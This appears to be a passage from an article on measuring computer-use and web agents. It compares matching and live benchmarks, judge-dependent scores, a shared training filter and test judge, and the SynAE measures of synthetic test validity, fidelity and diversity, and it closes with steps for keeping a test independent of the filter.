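A capable agent can also score low on matching tests. *UItron* (2025) tested models on Chinese phone apps and found that the same model consistently scored higher in live tests than in matching tests. An agent in a live test can take another route or recover from a mistake, while a single mismatch fails the whole task in a matching test. If its errors were independent, an agent that matches 50% of steps would reproduce a complete run of 7.6 steps only about once in 200 attempts, but it might finish the task far more often.

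Developers can accept more than one answer when they test an agent. In *OpenCUA*'s benchmark, people listed several valid actions for each step, and models with higher step scores also completed more live tasks within a limit of 15 steps. *ElderBench* (2026), a test of phone agents for older adults, collects several human runs of each task and merges matching screens into a graph. An agent succeeds if it reaches the final screen along any recorded path and then declares the task finished. GUI-360° has only one accepted run per task, so it has none to merge, because its pipeline drops a task once a run is accepted.

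### Reading the gains from training

Mu and colleagues fine-tuned two models on the training split and tested them on the benchmark.

| Model | Question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Locating an element | 35.8% | 82.3% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Locating an element | 62.3% | 82.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Next action, screenshot only | 17.5% | 50.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Next action, with list of controls | 14.2% | 25.8% |

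The smallest of these tests had about 20,000 steps, so chance can't explain the gains. The students became better at finding controls in Office. In Word, the share of steps with the right function rose from 63% to 81%, and the share with the right arguments rose from 16% to 49%, so most of the improvement was in choosing where to click or what to enter.

UI-TARS started 26 points ahead of Qwen and finished level with it. Training on these three applications may have made UI-TARS's earlier training elsewhere redundant, or vague thoughts and wrong targets in the reference answers may have limited both models' scores.

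The gains don't show how well the students would do outside this dataset. Mu and colleagues split the data by run, not by document. The 4,712 accepted PowerPoint runs come from at most six templates, an average of at least 785 per template, so a student has almost certainly practised on the presentations in its test. It may also have learned the teachers' habits, such as when to call a function instead of clicking, which earn points here but don't necessarily help a user. Testing on new documents in the same applications would show whether the gains depend on familiar documents, and live tasks with a check of the saved file would also show whether they depend on the teachers' habits.

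### When the judge sets the score

On live benchmarks, an agent can choose its own route, but a judge usually decides whether it succeeded. Rosset and colleagues used the Universal Verifier to rescore runs from three web benchmarks by two agents, Fara-7B and one that ran on GPT-5.

| Benchmark | Agent | Benchmark's own judge | Universal Verifier, outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | Fara-7B | 74.6% | 37.9% |
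| WebVoyager | GPT-5 | 90.6% | 71.0% |
| Online-Mind2Web | Fara-7B | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Online-Mind2Web | GPT-5 | 62.0% | 48.6% |
| WebTailBench | Fara-7B | 39.6% | 23.2% |
| WebTailBench | GPT-5 | 62.5% | 39.9% |

GPT-5 stays ahead under both judges, but switching judges widens its lead on WebVoyager from 16 points to 33 and narrows it on WebTailBench from 23 to 17. A developer measuring how much a new agent improves on an old one would therefore get a different result from each judge.

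The lower scores aren't necessarily correct, because the Universal Verifier is also a model judge and rejects about a third of successful runs. If its error rates on either set of human-labelled Fara-7B runs also hold on WebVoyager, the Rogan–Gladen correction gives Fara-7B a real success rate of 49% to 55%, between the two judges' figures. The same correction gives GPT-5 a success rate above 100%, so the verifier's error rates must be different on GPT-5's runs.

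Human labels don't establish which judge is more accurate on Online-Mind2Web either. The published agreement figures imply that outside annotators passed about 28% of 106 Fara-7B runs before they saw the Universal Verifier's verdicts and about 16% afterwards. The first figure is closer to the pass rate from the benchmark's own judge, and the second is closer to the Universal Verifier's. The comparison is rough because the sample may not be typical. The benchmark's judge would have accepted nearly half of these runs, compared with 32% of the full set.

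### The same judge as filter and examiner

For Fara-1.5, Awadallah and colleagues kept a live-web run for training only if the Universal Verifier gave it a process score of at least 0.8. They then tested the trained models on benchmarks including WebTailBench v1.5, where a rubric judge scores the runs, again with a threshold of 0.8. The rubric judge and the Universal Verifier come from the same work by Rosset and colleagues.

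A fault in this judge can therefore affect both the training data and the test results. Suppose the judge tends to accept prices that the agent states confidently but never checked. The filter lets such runs through, and the student learns to state unchecked prices and then gets credit for them on the test. Preference leakage could make this worse, because the judge is related to the teacher. The teacher was GPT-5.4, and the WebTailBench judge combines GPT-5.2 and o4-mini.

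The risk is plausible, but nobody has measured a bias. The other tests give some indication of its size.

| Test | Who or what decides | Fara-7B | Fara-1.5, 9B | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebTailBench v1.5, process | Judge related to the filter | 48.8% | 64.5% | 15.7 |
| WebTailBench v1.5, outcome | Judge related to the filter | 24.1% | 32.3% | 8.2 |
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 73.5% | 86.6% | 13.1 |
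| Online-Mind2Web | WebJudge with o4-mini | 34.1% | 63.4% | 29.3 |
| New tasks on the six imitation sites | Database changes or stored answers | 18.8% | 71.8% | 53.0 |

If the shared judge had greatly inflated the results, WebTailBench might show the largest gains, but its gains are among the smallest. The filter used the process score, so a bias might also have raised process scores more than outcome scores, but both rose by about a third in relative terms. These are weak tests because the benchmarks differ in difficulty and room for improvement.

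A fairly small bias in the judge could still matter. If Fara-1.5 and Fara-7B both truly succeeded on about 25% of runs, the judge would produce the whole 8.2-point gain in outcome if it accepted failed runs from Fara-1.5 at a rate 11 percentage points higher than failed runs from Fara-7B. Results elsewhere make some real improvement likely, but they don't rule out a bias of a few points.

None of the other tests is fully independent. WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web use different judging procedures, but all three live benchmarks and the teacher rely on OpenAI models. On the imitation sites, the developers removed test tasks that overlapped with training tasks. However, the student trained on the same six sites, and a model still interprets the database changes.

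The training filter and the test can also apply the same standard of good conduct. The original WebTailBench judge penalised agents that stopped at a page asking for customer details, even if they could continue only by inventing a name and address. Awadallah and colleagues changed the rule so that stopping counts as success when the agent lacks those details. The new rule is better, but it also rewards behaviour that their training filter selects for. Agents trained under another policy may do worse on such tasks without being less capable.

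People could measure the bias directly by labeling failed WebTailBench runs from Fara-1.5 and from an agent that never trained on data this filter selected. They could then compare the share of each agent's failures that the judge accepts. If it accepts 8% from one agent and 18% from the other, about 85 failures from each would be enough to tell the difference from chance.

A cheaper check is to rescore some runs with a judge from another family. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) did this for an agent that searches the web and writes reports with citations. The researchers had improved the agent's prompt using scores from judges of one family, so the measured gain could have been an artefact of those judges. On 12 tasks not used for tuning, the original judges measured a gain of 0.069 and Claude Opus 4.8 measured 0.129. One of the researchers also labelled 48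 citations without seeing the verdicts. The original judge of factual support agreed with 80% of these labels and was usually too lenient when it disagreed. Twelve tasks are too few to show that the gain was larger under the new judge, but the result gives no sign that the gain was an artefact of the original judges.

### Comparing a synthetic test with real data

Even with an unbiased judge, a test can be misleading if its tasks differ from the agent's real work. Wang, Maddi and colleagues (2026), in *SynAE*, propose a set of measurements for synthetic tests of agents that call tools. Developers compare a synthetic dataset with a real one on three properties:

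- Validity is the share of items in which the recorded tool calls or final answer do what the user asked.
- Fidelity is similarity to the real data, for example in the number of requests per conversation, the tools used and the order in which the agent calls them. It also covers whether agents find the two sets equally hard and rank the same on both.
- Diversity is how much the items differ from each other.

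One diversity measure, the Vendi score, starts with a table K of the similarities between all m items. If λᵢ are the eigenvalues of K/m, the score is

V = exp(−Σᵢ λᵢ log λᵢ)

One measure of the diversity of m items ranges from 1, if they are all identical, to m, if no two have anything in common. A second measure is the entropy of properties that the developer chooses, such as the city and type of attraction in a tourist's request.

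Wang and colleagues tested the measurements by damaging existing benchmarks in known ways. As they replaced more of the correct tool calls or answers with wrong ones, measured validity fell. When copies of one conversation made up 90% of a set of 225 sightseeing conversations, the Vendi score for instructions fell from about 9 to 1.5.

In another test, they blanked out parts of the instructions and had a model fill the gaps. With 90% blanked out, the data became more varied by Vendi score, which rose from 9.8 to 25.0, but less varied by the entropy of cities and attraction types, which fell from 4.3 to 2.5. Three agents still ranked in their original order, although the conversations had changed a great deal. The agents' models had about 1, 4 and 8 billion parameters, so the order was probably easy to preserve, and the result is little evidence of whether such a test could separate two similar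 agents.

A case study shows how fixing one property can harm another. The researchers removed 90% of the conversations about certain kinds of attraction, such as sport, and then tried to restore the variety. The complete set had a diversity score of 0.72, and each score combines several measurements.

| Dataset | Validity | Fidelity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced set | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.48 |
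| Keywords replaced | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| New conversations by Llama 3.1 8B | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| New conversations by GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.70 |

Replacing "art" with "sporting" in a request made the set more diverse, but the agent in the conversation might still ask whether the user preferred museums or concerts. An agent tested on such a conversation could lose points for a sensible answer.

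By default, the validity check is a model judge, so it has the same weakness as the filters it might replace. Wang and colleagues used Mistral-7B, which had an F1 of 0.86 and a κ of 0.61 against human labels on 100 items. A judge with that error rate can detect a drop to 0.82, but it can't reliably distinguish a dataset that is 98% valid from one that is 99% valid. Developers who have a program that can check validity can use it instead.

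The fidelity measurements could also be applied to a test made of accepted runs. Comparing the test with all the tasks that entered the pipeline, instead of with the training split, would show how far the filter has shifted the test towards tasks that the teacher finds easy.

### Keeping the test independent of the filter

Developers who build training data and a test with the same pipeline can reduce these problems if they plan the test first:

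1. Choose the test tasks before running the teacher, and keep those it fails. People should confirm that each one is possible.
2. Separate training and test data by document, website or source, then search for near-duplicates. For PowerPoint in GUI-360°, this would mean reserving one or two of the six presentations for the test.
3. Check the final state with a program where possible. If only recorded screens are available, accept several valid actions per step.
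4. Score the test with a different judge and different rubrics from those of the filter, preferably using a model from a family that supplied neither the teacher nor the filter.
5. Have people label some runs from every agent in the comparison without seeing the judge's verdicts.
6. Reserve some tasks for a single final test. If developers adjust the filter each time they see a test score, they gradually fit the training data to the test.
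7. Publish the judge's model and version with every score, and rescore the older agents when either changes.
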